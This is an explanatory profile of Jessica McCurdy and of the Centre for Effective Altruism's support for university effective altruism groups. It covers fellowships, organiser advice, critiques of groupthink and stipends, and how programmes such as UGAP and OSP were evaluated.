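# Jessica McCurdy on running effective altruism groups at universities

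## Who is Jessica McCurdy, and what do university groups do?

Jessica McCurdy is a community builder in effective altruism who has spent most of her career helping students run university groups. She co-led the group at Yale as an undergraduate. She then headed support for university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and later for all types of groups. From 2025 she headed CEA's work on growth. She left CEA in 2026.

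Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. It began at Oxford in the late 2000s. According to *How to Solve Everything* (2019), a profile of the Yale group in the student magazine The New Journal, effective altruists try to work out which problems are most urgent (common answers include global poverty, animal suffering and artificial intelligence) and then which jobs and charities do the most about them. The movement was once known for sending graduates to Wall Street to earn money and give away their salaries, but by 2019 it treated that as one path among several. Shelly Kagan, who teaches ethics at Yale, told the magazine that people might also worry that governments can change more than individuals can, so perhaps effective altruists should work on politics.

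The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs many of the movement's shared services. It organises the EA Global conferences, hosts the EA Forum (a discussion site where McCurdy has published much of her writing), teaches online courses, and gives groups money, mentoring and materials. CEA is not large, though its core staff grew from 42 to 66 during 2025, according to its August 2026 job advert, *Director of Community Growth*.

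### A group's term

In 2019, the Yale group had about 700 students and recent graduates on its mailing list and 25 who took an active part. Groups spend much of the term trying to get people on the mailing list to become active.

Organisers, the students or recent graduates who run the group, start by recruiting. They stand at a table at the activities fair, email whoever signs up and hold an information session. Turnout can be small. At Yale's session in spring 2019, McCurdy's co-president, Frankie Andersen-Wood, spoke to five students and warned them that nobody learns effective altruism in two hours.

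The longer version is the intro fellowship, a course of weekly readings and small-group discussions. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) gives the usual length as about eight weeks and counts 184 people who had completed one through a group that summer. Yale's autumn 2022 fellowship met for an hour on Wednesdays and covered topics ranging from animal rights and utilitarianism to the chance that AI might wipe out humanity. The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024) includes a visitor's description of the last meeting, which was on critiques of EA. It included a reminder that the fellowship works better when everyone does the readings, and one undergraduate leader and four fellows had a Vox article to discuss.

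Organisers learned how to run groups partly from their mistakes. In summer 2020, students from Yale, McGill and Northeastern ran an online fellowship together, choosing participants through interviews and two rounds of deliberation. When asked whether they would recommend it, 87% of the fellows gave it 9 or 10 out of 10, and the *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* advised other groups to be selective too. A note later added to the top of the post withdraws that advice because the selection process had not predicted who stayed engaged.

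Alongside the course, an organiser meets members one to one to hear what they think of the ideas and what they might do about them. McCurdy thinks this sort of repeated personal contact matters a lot. In *Rekindling the Fire*, McCurdy (2024) used herself as an example. She had already decided that it was right to take the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a share of one's income, but she took it only after watching people she respected in her group do so. Yale's group later built a week around the pledge, with speakers, tables and one-to-one meetings, according to *Yale Effective Altruism* by Dwight Hall, the university's centre for student service groups. This kind of influence could also push people into things they do not believe in. McCurdy said in the talk that pressure and aggressive recruiting would go against EA's commitment to truth-seeking, and that members should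 have other communities in which to think about what they value.

Retreats and conferences extend this contact over a weekend and include people from outside the university. On a 2023 panel, *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)*, McCurdy said that a retreat she once ran had led to "possibly two counterfactual" hires, meaning people who would not otherwise have gone to work at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder. She wrote on the EA Forum that participants used to routinely contribute to the cost of retreats, and that she wanted more groups to try this again, with help for anyone who could not pay.

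The groups' other activities are meant to lead to career advice. Groups hold workshops, introduce members to people already in a field, and tell them about openings. McCurdy said in 2024 that she had sent hiring managers more than 50 lists of organisers she would recommend.

CEA calls the people it hopes university groups will produce "highly engaged EAs". These are people who care about others impartially, at least in part, think very carefully about how best to help, and take significant action as a result, most likely through their careers. Someone who loves arguing about trolley problems but never acts would not qualify, nor would a tireless volunteer who has never asked whether another cause might need the time more.

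Counting this way makes sense because a mailing list like Yale's, with 700 names, shows very little about what anyone did. CEA wants people working on the problems, and its groups team has at times used the number of highly engaged people per unit of staff time as its guide. In *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, the university team set a more concrete target in 2024. It hoped that by 2027 each of a few chosen groups would have eight or more highly engaged members graduate every year. McCurdy also emphasizes action, writing in a Forum comment that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She adds that with every metric there is a risk that people will chase the number and forget the purpose. This metric is also difficult to use because somebody has to judge what counts as careful thought or significant action.

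### McCurdy's career

McCurdy says she got involved in EA groups in 2017. She studied cognitive science at Yale and was co-president of its EA group by February 2019, when she told The New Journal about late-night discussions of moral thought experiments ("How many chickens is a human life worth?"). She said on the 2023 panel that she had tested her fit in several areas before settling on community building, and joked that running the group had taught her far more practical skills than her classes.

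According to her Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) staff biography, *Jessica McCurdy*, she began at CEA in "scalable" university support, meaning help that a small staff can give to many groups at once, and later led the University Groups team. By June 2022 she and Jesse Rothman were running the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), CEA's mentoring programme for new groups. In a staff announcement, *CEA's Managing Director is leaving CEA to join a new DC field-building organization* (Dalton, 2022), Max Dalton, then the head of CEA, credited the pair with helping to seed more than 30 groups. According to McCurdy, CEA planned to spend about $1.5 million on university groups that year, across roughly 75 campuses.

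In autumn 2023 the head of groups, Rob Gledhill, left for another post and McCurdy replaced him. Joris Pijpers took over the university team, which by then had more than 150 groups to support, according to McCurdy in *Why you should maybe apply to the CEA University Groups Team*.

She was unsure in those years whether to stay. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. AI was advancing quickly, and student groups focused on AI safety (reducing the risks from advanced AI) were going well. McCurdy told her audience in 2024 that EA community building had come to feel "a bit low-status" and that she had considered switching to a single cause. She stayed, partly because she thought she was better suited to EA groups and partly because she wanted to be one of the people who stood up for EA. But she also spent much of the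 year before that talk setting up a separate organisation to support AI safety groups. CEA's Uni Groups Team advertised for a co-founder in April 2024.

In 2025 she became Director of Community Growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), in charge of the teams for groups, courses and online products. In *Growing Requires Growth*, McCurdy (2026) reported that engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 25%, but acknowledged that she had used a lot of the groups team's capacity for the growth work, "and the Groups team suffered". In the same post she announced that she was leaving CEA, where she had spent her entire full-time career. By late November 2026 CEA's *Meet the team* page no longer listed her, and Kennan McClung was leading groups.

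McCurdy has made most of her arguments about student groups in a handful of posts and talks. In 2022 she gave a talk at EAGxBoston, a regional EA conference, on why universities matter. That July she published *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, which she wrote in her own voice and colleagues reviewed. *Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building* followed in May 2024, and *Rekindling the Fire*, a defence of groups organised around EA's general principles, that autumn. The reports on how CEA's programmes did are more often joint work or a colleague's. Pijpers wrote the one on UGAP's autumn 2022 round, and Li, McCurdy and two colleagues wrote *CEA is growing again* (2026), a post on the growth strategy.

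### The case for universities

Very influential people tend to have the most influence in their fifties or sixties. In her EAGxBoston talk, *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, McCurdy (2022) claimed that student organisers may be an exception, able to do an unusual amount of good in their early twenties.

On her slides, also titled *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, McCurdy starts her argument by calling university a "critical window" for students. They have not committed to a career, so a good argument can still change which one they choose. They are also forming friendships that will shape what seems normal to them later, and they are already thinking about their priorities. A 45-year-old lawyer may find the same arguments just as convincing but would have to give up far more to change careers.

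She also thought there was room for university groups to help. By her figure, the consulting firm McKinsey spends about a million dollars per campus per year, while college career offices often do little to help. A student organiser also knows the campus and its culture in a way that no outside organisation can.

The other half of the case is the multiplier effect. An organiser who persuades several people to take up high-impact work may do more good than by doing such work themselves. McCurdy's examples in 2022 included someone who had helped get plant-based meat into American fast-food restaurants and someone who had influenced $16 billion of pandemic funding.

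How much the multiplier is worth depends on what those people would have done anyway. Suppose a group sends five members into careers as valuable as the one its organiser gave up. If all five owe it to the group, the organiser has done five careers' worth of good. If the group only raised each member's chances by 20 percentage points, the expected gain is one career, and the organiser has broken even. (A student who organises for a year or two gives up much less than a career, so the bar is lower for them than for someone like McCurdy, who made it her profession.)

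McCurdy granted in 2024 that it is hard to say how much credit an organiser deserves, though she thinks the principle holds. Her reason, which she gave on the 2023 panel, was that people are strongly influenced by whom they spend time with and who happens to mention an opportunity. That seems right about twenty-year-olds. But it is also a reason to give organisers less credit, because a student who can be swayed by one chance meeting might have had a different one the next term, or might drift away again after graduation.

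She also cited survey figures. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of the community, 36.8% of respondents said an EA group had helped them get involved. Open Philanthropy asked people in careers it considered high-impact to name the four things that had mattered most to their path, and university groups ranked first. These figures are good evidence that groups are a common way into effective altruism. But both surveys covered only people who were already involved, and it is harder to tell how many of them would have found another way in.

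In her 2022 talk, McCurdy set out a very ambitious vision for 2024, in which most students at the top 200 universities would hear about EA and a dozen campus centres would have staff. One slide quoted a better-than-even chance that the best use of an undergraduate's time would include at least a year of full-time organising, without the condition on which that estimate depended. In her 2024 talk, she named only Oxford and Cambridge as having full-time organisers. In 2026, she described a more modest guiding vision for CEA's pilot programme at universities, which was to keep good groups going at top universities from one year to the next.

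### Reasons not to become an organiser

McCurdy told the 2022 audience that organising is not for everyone. Some people will not have much of a multiplier effect, perhaps because they are still learning the ideas, have little track record to show the students they hope to persuade, or attend a university that already has enough organisers. Others have something better to do, especially a time-sensitive opportunity.

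She spoke more openly about the drawbacks two years later. Organisers often work without a manager or colleagues to learn from. They rarely know whether they are doing well, because it often takes about two years for a group's work to lead to someone getting a high-impact job. Few people may come to an event they have worked hard to publicise. McCurdy suggests that anyone considering a policy career ask people in the field how an association with EA would look, though she thinks students overestimate the damage.

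She also worried about people starting too soon. Getting others involved is one of the easiest ways for an enthusiastic newcomer to contribute, but a newcomer may explain the ideas poorly. For UGAP, CEA wanted people to spend at least 25 hours engaging with EA before helping to start a group, and often preferred more. However, McCurdy had seen some great organisers come straight out of an intro fellowship.

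### A route into AI safety

These groups matter to AI safety because some of the field's people and institutions came out of them. BlueDot Impact, which runs large courses in AI safety and biosecurity, grew from its founder's work at the Cambridge group. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the Berkeley group, was leading Open Philanthropy's grant-making in technical AI safety by 2024. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, another speaker on the 2023 panel, said he had helped run a summer research programme for about 70 people while leading Stanford's group. He traced much of the early work on compute governance, the attempt to govern AI through the chips it needs, to one participant's internship in that programme.

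A former co-organiser sent McCurdy a list of 15 people from their old group who now work on global catastrophic risks. McCurdy wrote that some of them are perhaps among the ten people with the most effect on American AI policy in that area, but she said in the same post that her group's results are not the median. The list covers only successes, was drawn up by people who were in the group, and comes from one of the most selective universities in the United States. It shows that a student group can help bring people into AI policy within a few years, but it is little help in predicting what another group will achieve.

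It is now less clear that such people need to come through EA. McCurdy said on the panel that people could quite plausibly get into AI safety without it, so AI safety groups made sense. But Jeyapragasan, who had gone on to build AI safety groups around Harvard and MIT, was surprised by how many of the most involved members were already effective altruists or later became so.

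## What does McCurdy advise organisers to do, and what did organisers object to?

By the summer of 2022, students at 97 universities had applied for the next round of UGAP, CEA's training programme for new organisers. That July, McCurdy published advice from the programme's opening presentation. She took much of the wording from the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students. She said the advice was more about keeping a group from going badly than about making it excellent.

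### Advice for a new organiser

McCurdy advises organisers to start by being honest about what they don't know. A student leading a discussion has some authority, which makes it tempting to bluff. McCurdy thinks bluffing puts off the people a group most wants, because they are likely to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. A bare "I don't know" would probably disappoint them, so she suggests that organisers call the question interesting, admit they aren't sure, and propose looking together for what others have written.

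McCurdy also advises organisers to keep studying, because students won't get much out of a group whose organiser knows nothing. As a rough rule, she wants them to spend more than 20% of their organising time, or over two hours in a ten-hour week, learning about the world's big problems and where people disagree about them. The share changes over the year. Recruiting might take over 90% of the time for the first two weeks or so of term, and learning might take over 60% in the breaks. She also wants organisers to form and describe detailed views of their own rather than recite what effective altruists are supposed to believe.

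After the opening push, organisers should stop recruiting widely and spend their time "proportionately to impact". In practice this means many one-to-one meetings with the few members who seem ready to act on the ideas, and events meant for them, such as a session where they all apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. (She thinks larger groups may have room for more outreach.)

McCurdy also advises organisers to have fun. She recommends board games and trips to the beach, partly because people find it easier to talk about their careers and deepest values with friends. If the organiser isn't looking forward to the next event, probably nobody else is either. But she warns that a group can become so pleasant that its goal becomes keeping itself going, when a good share of its members should be leaving to work on the problems.

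McCurdy is firmly against the hard sell. She advises organisers to present EA as an opportunity and avoid making people feel guilty, although she admits she got into it herself through a Peter Singer talk that was "very guilt trippy". If someone stops coming and doesn't respond to a few messages, the organiser should usually let them go. Groups shouldn't give up impartiality, or the willingness to work on whichever cause turns out to matter most, just to keep people who disagree with those principles. But they should check whether students from ethnic minorities or poorer backgrounds leave more often than others, because something other than the ideas may be driving them away. New groups are especially prone to this because early members tend to resemble the founders.

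### The argument for depth

Most of this advice rests on the argument that some people have far more impact than others. Someone who compares causes carefully and then chooses a career on that basis may do orders of magnitude more good than someone who redirects a few donations. Attendance, which free snacks will raise, is as poor a measure of this impact as the size of a mailing list. Because an organiser's hours are limited, it makes sense to spend most of them on a few people.

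CEA applied the same reasoning to its own work. McCurdy explained in a later Forum comment that CEA's large programmes had focused on organisers because the evidence suggested that much of groups' impact came from the organisers themselves.

The argument tacitly assumes that an organiser can tell early on who those few people are, or at least pick them better than chance. If one of twenty fellows will eventually do most of the good, an organiser who picks five at random to focus on has a one in four chance of including that person, which is no better than giving everyone a little attention.

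McCurdy had already tested something close to this at Yale, in the analysis that led the group to withdraw its advice to be selective. The organisers had noticed that a couple of people who had barely got into the fellowship were becoming some of the group's most involved members. McCurdy and Thomas Woodside, another organiser, then checked whether interview scores had predicted involvement. Interviewers had scored applicants from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The organisers later ranked the fellows in each round by how involved they had become, with group president at the top and dropping out of the fellowship at the bottom. Each ranking included at most 17 people, so the four rounds covered at most 68 fellows.

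They compared the two orderings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if the orderings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Round | Applicants interviewed | Rho | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

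None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are too wide to rule out much. In autumn 2019 the true correlation could have been as high as 0.69, which would have made the interviews very useful.

A second problem, which commenters raised, is that the analysis covered only people who had been good enough to get in. Height doesn't predict much among professional basketball players either, although teams are right to choose tall ones. Woodside, who posts as ThomasW, accepted that applicants had already passed several filters before anyone scored them, but said the claim was only that Yale's scores hadn't helped to narrow them down further. The selection problem should be smaller in the two spring rounds, because Yale admitted most applicants in both, and neither round shows any sign of a positive relationship.

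Interviews also take a lot of time and allow unconscious bias, so it seems reasonable to have wanted some evidence that they worked before continuing them. The group decided to accept everyone above a basic standard and recruited six facilitators so it could take up to 30 fellows.

The Yale result is evidence against using applications to predict who will get involved. In 2022 McCurdy advised organisers to take an easier approach and wait to see who turns up, asks questions and seems willing to act. This still assumes that the people who are keen in their first year will be the ones doing important work ten years later. Yale's measure can't test that assumption because it tracked involvement in the club, so a fellow who went straight into pandemic policy and never came to another meeting would have ranked near the bottom.

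### What makes a fellowship work

If organisers can't predict who will get involved, the fellowship's effect on everyone who takes it matters more. McCurdy gave her view in 2023, in an exchange with Camille, an organiser at ENS, a small and highly selective university in Paris. Camille had found that students there wouldn't do the readings. The group replaced the fellowship format with presentations that included exercises and debates, and held each session twice a week so that busy students could attend one.

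McCurdy was surprised to hear that students had no time. She had heard this from many universities whose groups later did well, and asked whether ENS students were really busier than those at MIT. Camille couldn't say exactly, but remembered 25 hours of class a week during a master's degree, and hearing that every two hours of class meant another three or four hours of work. That would come to more than 60 hours a week.

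McCurdy suggested having people do the reading during the session. She called fellowships "the most successful (but far from ideal) innovation in groups", and thought they worked mainly because the same people met regularly. Camille had tried reading in the session once or twice and planned to do it more.

If McCurdy is right about this, a group can change or drop most of the syllabus and keep much of the benefit, as long as people come back each week. A lot would also depend on what the regulars are like and who stops coming.

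### Driving away the sceptics

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), which McCurdy named as an influence on her advice, is about people who stop coming to EA groups. Its author had read about EA for years before university, but was put off when the local group offered a walk with a committee member who would give career advice. It felt like something a religious society would do. A friend elsewhere joined an intro fellowship whose organisers invited objections. When he raised some in the first session, they thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and then built on the claims he had questioned. Other organisers read their pitch from a script, or kept notes on one-to-one conversations in a contacts database without asking.

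The post describes two hypothetical students at a first session. Alice has heard many clever people argue for strange things, so she pushes back and suspends judgement. Bob has no idea what to do with his life and would like someone to tell him. An organiser who wants as many highly engaged members as possible by the summer will spend the term on Bob. If every group does this, the movement slowly fills up with people like Bob and loses people who are good at working out what matters most. When asked which skills were in short supply, the movement's leaders ranked this one above technical AI expertise.

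This is plausible, but there was little evidence that it was happening. One commenter pointed out that Alice and Bob are invented, and that you could just as easily imagine the sceptic joining and the believer going to another stall. The nearest thing to a count came from a Cambridge organiser, who said volunteers at a nearby stall had overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult, out of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed through the fair.

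McCurdy's advice answers part of the complaint. She tells organisers to avoid sales tactics, admit uncertainty and ignore attendance figures. But *Bad Omens* also criticises using the number of highly engaged people as a target, and McCurdy still directs organisers towards the most engaged members. Two years later, CEA was setting targets for highly engaged graduates. Her advice to accept that some people leave has a similar weakness. Organisers can't tell whether someone left because they reject impartiality or because, like Alice, they got no answer. *Bad Omens* suggests offering people who quit the fellowship pizza in return for their honest opinion, which is cheap and seems worth trying.

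McCurdy returned to the problem in a talk in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2023, and a written version came out in May 2024. She used made-up organisers to illustrate three ways of putting people off.

Zealous Zack meets a student, Skeptical Serena, who asks whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of a charity's work. He tells her that there are 20-year studies and that it works. She starts to object, but he has already moved on to the next person. Serena is much like Alice, and McCurdy again concludes that a group run by Zack ends up full of people who are easily persuaded.

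Overly Open Otis has the opposite problem. A member wants the group to spend time on a cause that has affected them personally, and Otis agrees because people in EA disagree about lots of things. The group then has less time for causes where it could do far more good, and outsiders get a confusing idea of what EA is.

When a member tells Exclusionary Enid that they want to work on conflict between great powers, she replies that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, so it isn't that important. The member thinks such a war might make other catastrophes more likely but doesn't say so, and Enid concludes that the member hasn't understood the argument. McCurdy thinks this failure is less common and that organisers often fall into it while trying to avoid the other two.

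It is hard to avoid acting like either Otis or Enid. When a member asks for an evening on a cause the organiser thinks is unpromising, agreeing is a little like Otis and refusing is a little like Enid. McCurdy's advice is mostly about how to talk with the member. In her ideal group, each organiser knows at least one cause well enough to discuss it in detail and can refer newcomers to someone who knows the others. A member can then get a serious hearing without the group changing its plans.

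She also gave organisers questions to ask themselves, such as whether everyone in the group believes the same things. She acknowledged that people who have been put off rarely fill in a survey or agree to a meeting. Her evidence was anecdotes from almost seven years around student groups, and she said she might be overestimating how long a bad first impression lasts. She had once presented organising as the default choice for students, but she thought she had overcorrected, becoming so aware of the risks that she spent a year sounding less enthusiastic than she should have.

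One reader of McCurdy's 2022 advice thought she was worrying about the wrong thing because, in their limited experience, organisers are too humble. The commenter argued that newcomers who ask about some other cause often want to know what effective altruists think of it, and that there is often a clear answer, so giving it is more honest than saying that EA respects many values. This fits McCurdy's advice better than it first seems, because she wanted organisers to study so that they would have something to say, and Zack's mistake was to brush off a good question. Still, a nervous first-year who reads that they are "a fellow explorer" may well conclude that they should never sound sure of anything.

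### The Columbia critique

The harshest criticism came in August 2023 from Dave, who had just resigned as president of Columbia's group. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he described joining the intro fellowship as a first-year and, three months later, flying to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. The retreat was for organisers interested in longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. Almost everyone he met there told him AI safety was the most important cause. He went home believing it, but some months later decided he had been duped.

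He then treated others in much the same way. At the end of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three.

Dave thought this was how groups came to agree. Students who liked the early weeks on charities and animals, but not the later ones on extinction and AI, would conclude they didn't belong. Those who stayed could say they cared about AI safety without anyone asking why, while anyone who doubted it had to explain themselves.

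In the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, some people objected that two students out of five is hardly groupthink, and that nobody expects you to study climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. Both points seem right, but neither justifies the follow-up, which gave two students a path into the movement and left the other three without one. A former organiser elsewhere felt sure they could get CEA funding by falsely claiming to prioritise AI safety. An organiser at Waterloo in Canada recognised none of this, since their group had no fellowship or paid organisers and helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier.

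McCurdy replied, though not on behalf of CEA as a whole. She shared the worry about how groups think, and granted that her published advice should perhaps have led with concrete examples. She said that when CEA screened organisers, interviewers put several counterarguments to them, and most often turned a group down because, roughly, its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them. CEA told those organisers to read more and apply again. She admitted that some people got through who shouldn't have, and that CEA sometimes knowingly took students who were still learning.

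That is a good reason to expect better organisers, but it does little to change the incentives they face once they start. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, pointed out in the same discussion that it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He suggested giving AI safety its own movement, so that EA could go back to treating the best cause as an open question. McCurdy found many of his points compelling.

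### Retreats and pay

Dave objected that retreats switch off people's "epistemic immune system". For five days you hear confident people argue for things you know little about, with no time to read the other side. You may not want to disagree with the people who invited you, or with your new friends. Even if you look into the arguments afterwards, you start from an unusually strong belief that they are right.

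McCurdy apologised to him because he had been to one of CEA's own events for organisers, and called retreats "high-variance". Her first few had been intense and she had often felt that she didn't belong, which she thought was bad. But she didn't regret going, and she rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgement. She argued that students rarely get a few days to think about what they want to do with their lives, and that meeting someone who already works on a problem can make it seem possible for them too. She also said, and repeated in 2024, that people should have other communities to go back to.

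Both could be describing the same weekend. A retreat changes minds by taking people away from their usual surroundings and putting them among people who have already acted on the ideas, and it does this whether or not the ideas are right. One commenter who had worked on rationality workshops with a similar atmosphere said the staff there deliberately taught ways of thinking and kept their views on AI out of it. A student retreat could do the same, and could also set aside an afternoon for reading the best case against what people heard that morning.

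Dave said he had received "an outrageous amount of money" to run a student club, and that it hadn't made him take the job more seriously. He said most organisers he knew came from wealthy families. He proposed paying only those who needed it, or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which offered American undergraduates the full-time equivalent of $45,000 to $80,000 a year, or about $22.50 to $40 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. One commenter said campus jobs at Haverford College paid $9 to $10 an hour.

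Another commenter worried that the money could affect what organisers believed. If organisers thought funders preferred groups that promoted AI safety, they might gradually come to prefer it themselves without noticing why. But a paid organiser reported at least doubling the time they spent on their group because they no longer felt guilty about neglecting more important things. These are two people's accounts of their own motives, so we can't infer from them how pay affects organisers in general.

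McCurdy conceded more on stipends than on retreats. She noted that Open Philanthropy ran its scheme without CEA's involvement, but CEA also paid some smaller stipends. It had stopped giving them by default, so organisers now had to ask. It also held back part of the money until the end of term to check that they had done the work. She said organisers shouldn't expect to be paid, and that CEA was considering ending the stipends. She was sympathetic to paying according to need but thought need was hard to assess.

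At Yale, McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs, and being paid to organise let her spend the time on the group. In her last semester she didn't need the money, so she turned it down. Requiring students to ask for stipends comes fairly close to the need-based system Dave wanted, provided that those who can do without the money don't ask for it.

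## Did CEA's support work, and how was success measured?

Besides stipends, UGAP gave students starting a group a sample plan for the first term, training, a guide to useful resources and money for the group's costs, according to CEA's page on the programme. Some organisers went on a retreat at the end of the term. Participants said the most valuable part was the mentor, an experienced organiser who met them every week for the first one to three months and every two weeks after that. Participants used these meetings to discuss their plans and practical problems, and to get emotional support.

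In its autumn 2022 strategy, CEA said it ran UGAP because it saw easy gains at universities that had no group or whose group was fading out.

### The 2022 rounds

About 30 groups took part in UGAP in spring 2022, and about 50 more had said they were interested. CEA wasn't sure it would have enough mentors for them all, so before the autumn term it added a two-week online starter programme that was easier to get into. The starter programme accepted 81 groups, and 56 of them went on to UGAP.

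Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the starter programme at 8.63 out of 10 on average. McCurdy and three colleagues at CEA called the results "decent but not great". When asked how their plans had changed, twenty organisers described changes the team was enthusiastic about, seven described changes it was unsure about, and one described a change that slightly worried it. This suggests the programme affected what some groups planned to do, although the team was mostly checking whether organisers had moved towards its own advice.

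Some organisers felt they were in an interview when they had expected help, because the mentors were also assessing which groups were ready for UGAP. Printed materials arrived late, and more experienced organisers found the opening session repetitive. The team also thought it had encouraged a few people to start a group before they knew enough about EA.

The retrospective nevertheless defends growing so quickly, arguing that mistakes are easier to notice than missed impact. A smaller programme would probably have been tidier but helped fewer groups. This is fair, but it applies to almost any rushed programme, and the expected shortage of mentors never came. CEA merged the starter programme into UGAP and decided to admit only new groups in future.

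The autumn round of UGAP had 112 organisers from 63 groups in 21 countries. *Retrospective* (Joris Pijpers, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) reported an average rating of 9.04 from 58 organisers, slightly below the previous round's 9.2. The round took about 0.9 of a full-time post, which, from the team's breakdown, means roughly eleven months of one person's work, or three to four working days per group. This excludes outside mentors' time and the stipends, which 104 organisers received.

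This was a small amount of staff time if the support made much difference, but we can't tell from the rating whether it did. Only about half of the organisers answered, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to. A student who gets free advice and some money also has good reason to recommend the programme even if their group achieves little.

### Counting highly engaged members

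For a measure closer to impact, the team asked organisers how many of their members were highly engaged EAs, or HEAs. Organisers of 27 groups counted 104 to 119 in total. They said that 55 to 66 of these had become highly engaged that term, an average of 2.0 to 2.4 new HEAs per group.

The team thought organisers were likely to overestimate these numbers, and perhaps to credit the group with people who would have got involved anyway. Its own "very, very rough" guess was 15 to 25 counterfactual HEAs. It didn't explain how it got from the organisers' range to its own, or say whether the guess covered the 27 groups that had answered or all 63. The average would be 0.6 to 0.9 per group if it covered 27, or 0.2 to 0.4 if it covered all 63.

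A bigger problem, which appears in a footnote, is that the team compared what happened to a world in which the groups didn't exist, when many of them would have existed without UGAP. Twenty organisers described how their term would have gone without the programme. Ten said it would have been the same or very similar. Eleven said they would still have run a fellowship, six said they would not, and three said they would not have been organisers at all (some gave more than one of these answers). Almost all of them said they would have felt less supported or less confident.

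If the new HEAs all came through fellowships, and the six in 20 organisers who wouldn't have run one without UGAP were a typical share, UGAP was responsible for about 30% of the 15 to 25 new HEAs, or roughly five to eight people. Each would have taken CEA between one and a half and two and a half months of staff time, compared with two or three weeks if all the new HEAs were attributed to UGAP. This estimate of UGAP's effect could be too low, because a mentor can also improve a fellowship that would have happened anyway, or too high, because only 20 of the 112 organisers answered and they may not have been typical.

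Even two and a half months would be well worth it for somebody who went on to spend a career on an important problem, but it's hard to know how many of these people would. Pijpers and colleagues were "quite skeptical" of the HEA measure. It didn't specify which significant actions counted, organisers interpreted it very differently, and it left out what a group was like to be in. They used it because they had nothing better at the time and it let them make some comparisons. Organisers also had a reason to round up, because they were reporting these numbers to the organisation that mentored them and, in most cases, paid them.

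CEA then began asking about specific actions, such as taking the Giving What We Can pledge, getting advice from 80,000 Hours or working for an EA organisation. Pijpers, McCurdy and colleagues wrote in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (September 2023) that the pledges and advice calls alone seemed to justify the programmes' costs. They warned that it was tricky to work out what would have happened without the programmes, and gave no figures. A year later, the team was spending about 0.3 of a full-time post on evaluation and said it understood OSP's impact much better, but it again published no estimate.

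The costs are also unclear. In November 2024 a Forum user asked how much CEA had spent on university groups over the past year. Pijpers replied that staff and group expenses were the largest items, and said in December that he still planned to give a fuller answer but hadn't prioritised it. *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's progress report on 2025, says CEA still needed better evaluation to judge its cost-effectiveness. Rory Fenton, whom CEA hired to lead this work, said in February 2026 that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority.

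### From UGAP to OSP

Perhaps a fifth of the organisers in the autumn 2022 round had more experience than UGAP was meant for, and some of them found parts of it unhelpful. CEA therefore piloted the Organizer Support Program (OSP) for existing groups. In late 2023, it merged UGAP into OSP to reduce overhead. The CEA Groups Team (2024) said in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* that it had suspended guaranteed stipends at the same time because it believed the money could do more good elsewhere.

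| Round | Programme | Groups | Organisers | Likelihood to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | UGAP | 63 | 112 | 9.04 |
| Spring 2023 | UGAP | 26 | 33 | 8.94 |
| Spring 2023 | OSP | 57 | 70 | 7.29 |
| Autumn 2023 | UGAP | 29 | 43 | 9.34 (week three) |
| Autumn 2023 | OSP | 52 | 68 | 8.84 (week three) |
| Spring 2024 | Merged OSP | 63 | 98 | 9.1 (average for 2024) |
| Autumn 2024 | Merged OSP | 66 | 97 | 9.1 (average for 2024) |

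OSP's first rating in the table, 7.29, is low for a programme of this kind. CEA responded by matching mentors more carefully and writing a guide for participants. The next round's rating was much higher, but CEA collected it in the third week, and ratings may fall as the term goes on. In spring, OSP's rating fell from 7.97 in the middle of the term to 7.29 at the end. The programme probably did improve, but by less than the table suggests.

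In 2024, 189 organisers from 34 countries took part in OSP, and their average rating was 9.1. Organisers in 2022 had named stipends as one of the most valuable parts of UGAP, but losing the guaranteed payments doesn't seem to have made participants less happy. However, the students who most needed the money may never have applied, in which case the rating wouldn't include them.

### Retreats

CEA invited 38 UGAP organisers to a retreat after the autumn 2022 round, choosing those it thought would benefit most. In May 2023 it held a summit in London for organisers from established groups. The summit's average rating was only 7.68. Pijpers and colleagues thought they had been unclear about whom it was for and had left participants to work out too much of the programme. But attendees made about seven new connections on average, and the median attendee thought the summit was 3.5 times as valuable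 as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The team thought it had also led to useful coordination between groups.

A three-day retreat for 37 organisers in January 2024 went better, with ratings of 8.9 overall and 9.5 for motivation and connections. The CEA Groups Team listed some results, including a plan by several British groups to hold an event together, a Giving What We Can pledge that somebody took sooner than they otherwise would have, and a research project with a computer scientist. The team called these encouraging but noted that retreats were among its most expensive activities.

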